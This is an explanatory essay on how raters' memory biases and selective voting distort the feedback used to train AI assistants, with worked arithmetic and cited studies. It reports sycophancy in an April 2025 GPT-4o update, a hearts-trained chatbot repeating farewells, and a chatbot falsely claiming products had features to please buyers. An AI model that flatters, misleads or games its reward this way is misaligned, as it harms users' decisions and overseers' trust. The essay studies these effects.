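V is the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the best possible behaviour could still collect from there. Knox and colleagues illustrate the idea with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car begins on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

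| Clip | V(start) | Reward in clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

The clip that ends just before the crash has a higher total reward than the escape, 0 against −5, because nothing bad has happened yet, but almost anyone would prefer the escape. Even a rater who remembered both clips perfectly would weight the endings heavily, because they show what is about to happen, so correcting the rater's choice as if it were a memory error would make the data worse.

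In the delivery game, regret predicted people's choices clearly better than total reward did, but both left most of the uncertainty about those choices unresolved. Knox and colleagues report an average prediction loss of 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, where lower is better. In probability terms, the regret model typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing.

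The choice of formula also affected what an agent learned. With small sets of human preferences, training based on regret produced near-optimal driving more often than training based on total reward. With larger sets, both methods always did so, although regret usually did slightly better. If anything, the comparison favoured total reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help that method. Without that batch, the method did worse than driving at random.

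The study does not rule out a memory effect alongside foresight. Knox and colleagues calculated their correlations using a single measure of improvement that combined the start and the end, so the correlations can't show how much the end alone mattered. People also liked improvement in the cold-water experiments, where it had no bearing on the future.

A different set of clips could separate foresight from memory. Two drives of equal length would share a starting cell and an ending cell, and each would pass one coin, at the first step in one drive and at the last step in the other. Both drives would have the same total reward and the same regret, so either formula predicts an even split. If people consistently preferred the drive with the later coin, foresight could not be the reason.

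Regret may also be too hard for raters to judge. Assmus and colleagues object that people often don't know what the best possible behaviour would be, and so can't measure how far a clip falls short of it. They propose instead that raters imagine the agent continuing as it has begun. Raters would then prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same. This still gives weight to the end of the clip, but the rater only has to guess what this particular agent will do next. However, Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to find while keeping bad driving easy to recognise, and regret still predicted choices better.

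### Watching events unfold

How a clip is displayed affects how much the rater has to remember. Bewley and Lecue, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, distinguish static displays, such as a line on a graph, from videos. A graph shows the whole episode at once, but watching a video is an experience that takes time, so they expect the peak-end rule to affect raters' judgments of videos. They also warn that when two clips are shown one after the other, the first may influence how raters judge the second.

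In their experiments, Bewley and Lecue showed two short videos side by side on a loop, with no time limit. About 60 people used this display to compare behaviours in four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and steering a car around obstacles. Bewley and Lecue hoped that letting people watch every part many times would partly reduce the peak-end effect. They did not compare this display with one that played each video once, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

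Looping the videos should reduce the effect of recency more than the effect of peaks. The last thing a rater sees before choosing may be any part of a looping clip, so the ending is no longer always the most recent part. But a spectacular crash is just as striking each time it repeats. Unlike two paragraphs, two videos playing side by side also compete for attention. A rater watching the left-hand video will miss events on the right and may not wait for them to repeat.

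Bewley and Lecue see a more basic problem, which is that raters tend to judge what almost happened or what they expect to happen next. If a car narrowly misses an obstacle, raters may prefer the other clip even though there was no collision. Looping the clip can't change this, and often it shouldn't, because a near miss is good evidence of bad driving.

### How exposed each comparison is

Memory is least likely to affect a rater's choice when the two answers are short, stay on the screen and appear in random order. When answers are long, there is so far better evidence that raters skip text than that the order of the answers affects their choices.

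The risk is greater when one option disappears before the other appears. Chang and colleagues included a similar condition, in which workers saw one answer at a time and said whether they preferred it to the assistant's previous one. Unless workers could look back at the earlier answer, they had to compare the new one with their memory of it. The two answers also replied to different questions, so misjudging a question no longer affected the worker's view of both answers equally.

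Memory bias probably affects comparisons of recorded behaviour most when the clips are long and play once, one after the other. The rater can't inspect all the moments together, and has had more time to forget the first clip by the time they choose. No study described here measures the size of this effect. Knox and colleagues' results also mean that a strong preference for good endings would not be enough to show that the effect exists.

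Comparing assistants on long tasks could come to resemble comparing these clips more than choosing between short answers. An assistant may edit dozens of files before it reports that a program works. A rater who follows two such attempts in full has to remember a great deal, while one who reads only the final reports judges mostly how the attempts ended.

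## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users

Users need to remember little of an answer to vote on it, but salience can still distort their votes in two ways. Users may be more likely to vote on a striking answer than an ordinary one, which leaves most ordinary answers without a vote. A user's vote on one message may also reflect their opinion of the whole conversation, which depends on memory.

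### How few answers receive a vote

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent it about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, but voted on only about 200 of its replies (0.6%). They voted at least once in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attributed the low rate to a lack of motivation, since voting interrupts the developer's work.

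Reactions are even rarer on Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, where users can press and hold a message and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one.

Asking for a rating seems to produce far more responses. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 conversations with an older, partly scripted assistant for cooking and household repairs on Amazon's Alexa devices. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users rated 16.7% of conversations. The ratings still clustered at 1 and 5. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people mostly respond after a strong experience, but the clustering may also reflect many users having had a very good or very bad one. Users who completed a task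 gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05.

The Google logs contain a more direct sign that users are more likely to vote at striking moments. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect approval or frustration in the developer's next message. It found one or the other after about 8% of all replies, but after 16% of replies with a vote (32 of roughly 200). Developers were therefore about twice as likely to express approval or frustration after a reply they voted on as after replies overall, though the numbers are small.

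Votes and comments may also capture different reactions. At Google, negative comments outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because a developer has to explain what is wrong to get a better answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 votes on Anthropic's assistant Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up.

Much less is known about how voters differ from other users, because none of these studies asked non-voters for their opinions. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who use the chatbot for other things have less influence on the data. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, cites earlier evidence that the few people who give explicit feedback tend to be more expressive than other users. They are also more willing to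 give it about entertainment than about complex tasks.

Some serious failures may never receive a thumbs-down. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) asked 13 eBay users to show how they would report various problems with an AI feature. When the problem seemed harmful or technical, some users skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a reporting option or customer support.

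### What the missing votes hide

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and users are much more likely to vote on the delightful and bad ones. All the figures here are invented, but the overall voting rate of 1% is close to Google's:

| Type of answer | Answers | Voting rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delightful | 100 | 5% | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 100 | 3% | 0 | 3 |
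| All | 1,000 | 1% | 6 | 4 |

Ordinary answers make up 80% of the total but receive only 20% of the votes, so an update that made all 800 slightly worse would hardly change the vote counts. Turning 40 of them into delightful answers would add about two thumbs-up, as many votes as all 800 receive now.

Different voting rates can even make the vote totals contradict the majority's opinion. For example, a flattering answer shown to 1,000 users might delight 200 and mildly disappoint the other 800. If 5% of the delighted users vote and 0.5% of the disappointed ones do, the answer gets ten thumbs-up and four thumbs-down. Its approval rate is 71%, although 80% of users were disappointed.

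For the same reason, Claude's 79.8% doesn't measure how many users were satisfied. The true share would be about 92% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, and about 57% if the reverse were true. Sharma and colleagues warn that the votes may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic conversations. The mix of votes can also change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes become rarer, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the votes without becoming more common in use.

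Developers can include unrated answers in the data by treating the absence of a vote as a label. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, marking each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. This puts ordinary answers in the same category as bad ones. In the example above, 5% of delightful answers receive a thumbs-up, compared with 0.125% of ordinary answers and none of the bad ones. A model trained on these labels learns mainly what provokes a reaction. Han and colleagues found that their model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and judged that it would probably be useful only for improving tone and style.

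### Supporting evidence from online reviews

Online reviews are also voluntary, and researchers have studied who writes them in more detail. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most were very positive, some were negative and few were in between. The researchers' experiments and surveys confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review, so customers' opinions may be less divided than the reviews are.

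Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found that asking customers for reviews made the reviews less extreme and more representative. Evidently, many customers with moderate opinions had not posted a review without being asked.

Memory may partly explain why people rate extreme experiences more often than ordinary ones. In *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) compare a memory-based explanation with the usual ones, such as people getting more out of posting an extreme review. On the memory account, a hotel guest might forget an uneventful stay before reviewing it but still remember a terrible one. This explanation requires a delay between the experience and the review, so it applies less to a button directly below an answer. There, users probably don't vote on ordinary answers because they have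 no strong reason to.

### Votes that stand for a whole conversation

Users don't always agree on what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote rates. Frik and colleagues found that some eBay users thought it rated the content the AI had just generated, while others thought it rated the whole feature. They disagreed even when the feature had produced only one item. In the researchers' survey of 40 AI products, 32 collected feedback, but few asked about an entire chat. A user with an opinion of the whole conversation may therefore have to attach it to a single message.

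Suppose an assistant repairs a spreadsheet in its third turn. After three more turns, the user thanks it, then gives a thumbs-up to its reply, "You're welcome!" The vote credits that pleasantry for the earlier repair. It is also like a retrospective rating, so the peak-end rule could influence it. Sharma and colleagues treat votes on Claude as ratings of whole conversations, even though the buttons are attached to individual responses.

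Meta's data show what can happen when training credits such votes to the last message. Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on the reward model that predicts hearts, then randomly assigned users to them:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
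|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase is only about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a fall of 0.25 in this score means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

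The experiment shows that training on hearts made farewells more common, but not why users rewarded farewells. Users may give a goodbye a heart because it is warm, because they are about to leave and have a moment to react, or because the conversation went well. Only the last reason requires them to remember earlier turns, and even then the heart may be a fair judgment of those turns.

Han and colleagues recognise that it may be hard for a reward model to learn which part of a conversation led to a vote. They tested a related problem with Anthropic's early helpfulness data, in which raters had chosen between two answers. They randomly removed one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad according to the original choice. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the pairs, so a reward model can learn from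 isolated votes. However, each label came from a comparison of final answers, not from a judgement of an earlier turn. Every example also had a label, whereas real users don't vote on most answers.

Even when users explicitly rate a whole conversation, their ratings can be hard to explain from the transcript. Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators read 100 of the Alexa transcripts and rate them from the user's point of view. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' ratings. The researchers attribute the difference to the annotators' stricter standards, noting that annotators gave an average rating of 2.7 and users 3.4. But they had selected 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average in this sample was 3.0, and the gap was 0.3 rather than 0.7.

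Stricter standards also can't easily explain the low correlation, because marking every conversation down by the same amount would not change their order. Users must have been responding partly to things the annotators could not see or weighed differently. These could include the user's expectations, how the meal turned out, or selective memory of the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

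In the best-known case of user votes contributing to a problem in a major assistant, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' votes. OpenAI considered this signal useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that this had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

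The update that added the votes also changed how the model used newer data and ChatGPT's stored information about users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's accounts don't include a comparison with the same update trained without the vote signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the votes caused.

The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. In such trials, the company looks at votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The launch checks also included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable results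 from users over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it committed to blocking future launches over concerns about behaviour, even when trials with users went well.

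The case shows that immediate approval can influence votes, but it does not isolate a memory effect, because a user can enjoy flattery while the whole answer is on the screen. Delighted users may also have been especially likely to vote, but the company has not published the figures needed to check.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in users' votes on conversations with Claude. They used an AI classifier to identify conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion or scripting a message to a partner. These conversations received a higher proportion of thumbs-up votes than average. The proportion was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

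## Feedback given after days or weeks of use

A user who answers a survey about the past month with an assistant has forgotten many details of their conversations, and some of the feelings have faded. But the user may also have learned whether the assistant's advice was good, which is often impossible to know when a conversation ends.

### From remembered detail to general beliefs

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which holds particular events, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. A user needs episodic memory to recall that the assistant invented a reference last Tuesday, but only semantic memory to say that it is good with spreadsheets. In *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied how people's reliance on the two changes over time. They found that the peaks and endings of vacations predicted overall ratings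 one day and three weeks after the trip, but not seven weeks after it. The earlier ratings drew on episodic memory, and the later ones drew on both kinds.

Geng and colleagues count the weeks from the end of the vacation. Someone who answers a monthly survey is usually still using the assistant, and their latest conversation may be only hours old. Striking and recent conversations could therefore influence their answer, much as striking and recent moments of a vacation influenced how people rated it the day after. The seven-week result is more relevant to a survey about a finished project, or one a company sends to people who have cancelled their subscriptions.

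In other vacation studies, peaks and endings mattered less. In *A test of the peak-end rule with extended autobiographical events* (Kemp, Burt and Furneaux, 2008), 49 students on vacation texted daily reports of how happy they had been. Afterwards they could not recall how their happiness had changed from day to day. Several summaries of the daily reports still predicted their overall rating reasonably well, but the peak-end score was not an especially good predictor. Li and colleagues cite another study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days, in which the average predicted recalled happiness best, both immediately and a month later. This is compatible with Geng and colleagues' result, because peaks and endings can predict a rating even if the average predicts it better.

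Memory for a single event can be good after a week. In *Memory underpinnings of future intentions*, participants recalled an average of 8.3 scenes from a film a week after watching it, and more than 95% of their descriptions were detailed enough to match to a real scene. A month with an assistant is probably harder to remember, because it has no plot and many of the conversations are similar.

It is less certain that people switch to general beliefs once the details become hard to retrieve. *The effects of time frames on self-report* tested this idea by asking adults to rate their emotions and physical symptoms over periods of different lengths. When the period was longer, they took longer to answer and gave higher ratings, but they showed no consistent sign of switching. They answered in under three seconds on average, which leaves little time to recall separate memories from a whole month.

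If users do answer from general beliefs, their survey answers will be slow to reflect changes in the assistant. Someone who decided in spring that it was unreliable may still say so in autumn, after an update has fixed the problem. A good reputation can also outlast a decline in quality. Recent experience can still matter, but the relevant period may be longer than a conversation. Scharbert and colleagues found that the best and last weeks influenced some judgments of happiness more than single moments did.

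### Fading feelings and misdated events

The fading affect bias is the tendency for the feelings attached to unpleasant memories to weaken faster than those attached to pleasant ones. In a monthly survey, it would make users more forgiving of bad answers than they were at the time. It would also distort comparisons between assistants, because it would raise ratings more for an assistant that alternates between excellent and terrible answers than for one that is consistently decent.

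Suppose that by the time of the survey, good feelings have kept 60% of their strength and bad feelings only 30%. These figures and the session ratings are invented:

| Assistant | Feelings in 15 sessions | Average at the time | Average after fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | Ten at +3, five at −4 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Steady | Fifteen at +1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Users preferred the steady assistant while they were using it, but the survey would favour the erratic one, however many people answered.

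Recalled feelings can become less pleasant with time. In Strijbosch and colleagues' study of a virtual-reality film, students remembered the film as less pleasant and more arousing after a week than they had straight afterwards (arousal was 5.68 against 4.35 on a nine-point scale). In the four-week happiness study, people overstated past anxiety and stress more than past happiness. Neither result directly contradicts the fading affect bias, because the bias concerns how a memory makes people feel now, and both studies asked how people had felt earlier. A survey could therefore get different answers to "How satisfied are you?" and "How satisfied were you last month?"

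Telescoping is an error in remembering when something happened. In forward telescoping, people remember an event as more recent than it was, and in backward telescoping, they remember it as older. A user might blame this month's version of an assistant for deleting a file when the previous version deleted it six weeks ago. Forward telescoping could be especially likely for vivid failures if people take a clear memory as a sign that the event was recent.

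Misdating can hide part of an improvement. Imagine that 200 users experience a serious failure in September, 200 in October and, after an update, 100 in November. In each month's survey, users wrongly include 15% of the previous month's failures and leave out 5% of the current month's because they date them too early. The October survey then counts 220 failures and the November survey 125, a fall of 43% when the true fall was 50%. Telescoping would distort answers to a general question about satisfaction less, because users don't have to date anything, unless the company compares answers from before and after an update.

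### What studies of repeated use have measured

To find out how users summarise weeks with an assistant, researchers need the same people to rate every session and, later, the whole period. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) collected the session ratings in *MemUse*. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with Luke, an AI companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They held 1,872 sessions and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

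The main analysis used 1,270 sessions from 29 people. The researchers first removed sessions without a valid experimental condition or rating, which left 1,713. They then excluded two participants because of the quality of their messages, such as text pasted from an AI, and nine who gave almost the same rating every time. Excluding the nine makes sense for studying how one person's ratings vary, but in a monthly survey, such people's answers count as much as anyone else's.

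Sumida and colleagues tested whether users were more satisfied when Luke had better access to earlier conversations. They randomly assigned each session one of seven versions, ranging from one with only a summary of the past to one with every earlier turn. The model's accuracy on standard memory tests ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across these versions, but satisfaction hardly changed. Each version's average rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only version's, where one standard deviation is the typical variation in a person's own ratings. Including all 40 participants gave much the same result.

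This experiment varied the assistant's memory rather than the user's, but one finding suggests that a session rating can depend on what the user remembers of earlier sessions. In 48 sessions, users referred to something from a previous conversation or asked Luke about it. They were more satisfied, by about 0.56 standard deviations, when Luke's reply showed that it remembered. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few sessions, and some statistical tests found no reliable difference. Users could also read summaries of their past conversations before each session, so they probably remembered more than users of an ordinary assistant would.

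*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that opinions can change over a month even when people always rate immediately. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of a Llama model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and friendly, with jokes and claims of personal experience, and others cool and formal. Participants rated the model after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

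In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had slowly fallen and those of the formal versions had risen by about the same amount. Helpfulness ratings did not differ reliably between the two versions, and the gap stayed stable throughout the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like this kind of behaviour over time.

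A survey at the end of such a month could give different results depending on how people summarise the month. The friendly versions' advantage would be about 11 points if first impressions dominated, 7.4 if people averaged all their sessions, and 4 if they judged by the last one. With a final rating of how engaging the whole month had been, Kirk and colleagues' data could help to distinguish between a primacy effect, averaging and a recency effect.

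The end of a study may affect participants' answers. Every week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. A final survey would therefore partly measure how people feel about losing access, which a monthly survey of continuing users would not.

Several other recent studies also collect repeated judgments:

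- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI on five consecutive days, answer questions after each session and complete a further survey after the last.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) combined surveys after individual sessions with weekly ones. Its participants in the AI groups held 12 conversations over three weeks.
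- *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a trial of a stress-management chatbot, has ratings from before and after 769 sessions with 60 people. The ratings from before a session help to separate its effect from the mood in which the person arrived.

Researchers designed these studies to answer other questions. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, asked whether personalisation affects closeness, reliance and people's willingness to share information, and whether people later regret sharing it. Their final survey also came right after the fifth session, so even if that session strongly influenced people's answers, this would not show how they judge the week later.

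*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) asked participants about the same experience twice. After one session with a chatbot, 61.7% of users said they had had a sudden insight. A week later, 55.7% of those who answered said so. In a comparison group that completed only a survey, the figure rose from 19.3% to 22.8%. An insight is a striking moment, and most users apparently still remembered having one. But the groups at the two dates were not identical, so the small changes could reflect who replied.

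This problem grows with longer delays. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey. If, for example, 80% of those 439 were satisfied, the share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on how many of the others were satisfied. The researchers used a statistical correction for selective dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who did not reply.

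### What users learn after the conversation

Some changes in ratings are justified because users have since learned how the assistant's advice turned out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, as Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes, and found that the advice did not improve it. A user giving a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation could not have known this. However, the 75% figure relies on participants' memories, and some may have overstated how closely they followed the advice.

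Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, examined what happens when training relies on ratings that users give before they know the outcome. They start from the idea that the value of advice lies mostly in its consequences. A user who rates advice immediately has to predict those consequences, and the assistant can influence the prediction. The paper distinguishes two quantities:

foresight value = the benefit the user expects, based on their beliefs after the conversation

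hindsight value = the expected benefit according to a separate model of the world

An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Training on immediate ratings rewards both. The hindsight value comes from a simulation that does not depend on what the assistant told the user, so exaggeration can't raise it directly. This holds even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the assistant's claims don't affect the simulation's errors.

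Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised simulated customers on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The researchers scored each decision as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement
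- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 would score 0.8.

The training judgments came from a larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two interactions. It judged before seeing the outcome for one version of the chatbot, and after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out for another. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose but the quality of the decisions fell. In one example, the resulting chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the version trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

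The researchers then tested both versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people. Participants chose questions from a short list, read the chatbot's pregenerated replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, the researchers measured regret by letting buyers keep or return the product.

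| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05, well within chance, even though one chatbot was leading people into decisions that were, on average, worse than buying nothing. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with the quality of their decisions.

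This experiment tests the effect of knowing the outcome but not the effect of delay, because participants learned the outcome right after deciding, when the conversation was still fresh. The outcome was also the last thing they saw before the second rating, so recency may have added to its influence. This is a minor concern here, since a television that lacks the one feature the buyer needed deserves a low rating no matter when the buyer finds out. A bigger limitation is that the outcome was unusually clear, whereas people who follow advice about a career or a relationship may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

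The training result also depends on an AI judge. The human participants evaluated the finished chatbots but did not provide the feedback used to train them. The study therefore shows that a chatbot trained this way can mislead people, but it does not show how strongly training on their own immediate votes would have produced the same behaviour.

### The trade-off between memory and knowledge

A user who rates a conversation later may know more about its consequences than one who rates it immediately, but remembers less of what was said. This tradeoff depends on how quickly the results appear. Someone who asks for a repair to a program can often run it within minutes, before forgetting anything important. Someone who asks for a recipe may not taste the result until the evening. Advice about whether to accept a job may take a year to prove good or bad, and by then the user may not recall what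 the assistant recommended or how much it influenced the decision.

A user who never checks an answer learns nothing more about it by waiting to give feedback, and has more time to forget it. Luck can mislead users who do learn the outcome. Sound advice to take a job looks bad if the employer goes bankrupt, and reckless investment advice looks good if the price happens to rise. Such luck may average out across many users, unless the same event affects most of them. Knowing the result can also change how people remember the advice, for example by making a reasonable suggestion seem obviously foolish.

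Users who don't yet know the outcome may favour an assistant that makes confident promises, whereas users who have forgotten most of a month's use may favour one with a few memorable successes. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, learning the outcome lowered a chatbot's average rating by 1.09 points on a five-point scale. That is large compared with most of the memory effects that psychologists have measured, but the chatbot's training had rewarded it for raising false expectations. The outcome would surprise users less if an honest assistant had helped them with a routine task, so waiting to ask for feedback would help less. The best time to ask therefore depends on the task as well as on the user's memory.

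## How a memory bias passes into the reward model and the assistant

A memory bias reaches the assistant only if the reward model learns it from raters' choices and training then finds answers that exploit it. Research on these two steps has studied simulated raters or other biases, such as a preference for agreement. The argument that memory biases also reach the assistant this way therefore relies largely on arithmetic, which conversations A and B illustrate.

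### From turn ratings to a reversed preference

Conversation A is good until its last turn, and conversation B is mediocre until its fifth. A has the higher mean (2.67 against 1.83), but B has the higher peak-end score (3.5 against 2). To turn these numbers into choices, suppose that one point on the user's rating scale equals one unit of score in the Bradley-Terry formula. For raters who average the turns, the gap is 16/6 − 11/6 = 0.83 in A's favour, so:

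P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.83)) = 0.70

For raters who follow the peak-end rule exactly, the gap is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 0.18

Most people probably do something in between. A blended score gives a weight λ to the peak-end score and the rest to the mean:

blended score = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × peak-end score

The gap between A and B is then 0.83 × (1 − λ) − 1.5 × λ, or 0.83 − 2.33λ. It reaches zero at λ = 0.83 / 2.33 ≈ 0.36, and above that value most raters choose B.

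| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 2.17 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 0.36 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.67 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The flip point does not depend on the assumption about units. If each rating point were worth two units of score, averaging raters would choose A 84% of the time and peak-end raters 5%, but the preference would still flip at 0.36. The flip point varies between pairs, however. If B's first four turns had been rated 0 instead of 1, it would be 0.5. If the means differed by less than 0.17 and the peak-end scores still differed by 1.5, a λ of 0.1 would be enough to reverse the preference.

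The bias doesn't have to affect every rater. B wins the majority once 38% of raters follow the peak-end rule, even if the rest average.

### Why more labels do not repair it

More labels only make the reversed preference more certain, as with any error that raters share. At λ = 0.5, each rater chooses B with probability 0.58. With 25 labels, A would still win the majority by chance about one time in five, but with 1,000 it almost never would. The fitted gap converges to −0.33, whereas the ratings of the individual turns imply a gap of 0.83.

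Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a general version of this argument in their paper on raters under stress. They write the preference probability in the data as p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the probability without the distorting condition, f is the share of judgments made under it, and δ is the shift it causes. This probability does not depend on the number of labels. For A and B, p₀ is 0.70 and δ is about −0.5, so each additional 10% of raters who switch from averaging to the peak-end rule lowers the probability that A is preferred by about five percentage points.

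Shared working conditions can also make a dataset less informative than it looks. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide as much precision as 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumed figure, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work. Correlation within groups makes the average less certain but does not change the size of the shift.

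The usual check on a reward model, testing how well it predicts labels held back from training, will not expose the problem either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters supplied those labels, the test contains the same bias. At λ = 0.5, a reward model that scores B higher matches 58% of the held-back labels on this pair, and one that scores A higher matches 42%, so the developer would keep the first, which has learned the bias.

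### What the reward model can learn

Suppose that raters with a λ of 0.36 label many six-turn conversations, and the reward model learns to reproduce their blended scores. Raising an ordinary middle turn by one point then adds (1 − 0.36) / 6 = 0.11 to the conversation's score. Raising either the last turn or the best turn by one point adds a further 0.36 / 2, for a total of 0.29, or about 2.7 times as much.

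The peak-end score also depends on when the good turns come. If B's two good turns came at the start, its mean would stay the same but its peak-end score would fall from 3.5 to 2.5. The reward model would therefore give a higher score to the version that makes the user wait for the good turns.

A peak-end bias reduces the penalty for unremarkable errors in the middle of a conversation. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong date in the third turn of conversation A, and the user rates the turn 0 instead of 3 and moves on. The error lowers the plain average by 0.5 points but the blended score by only 0.32. The bias heavily penalizes an infuriating error, because that error can become the most intense moment of the conversation. If the user had rated the same turn −5, A's peak-end score would have dropped from 2 to −2.

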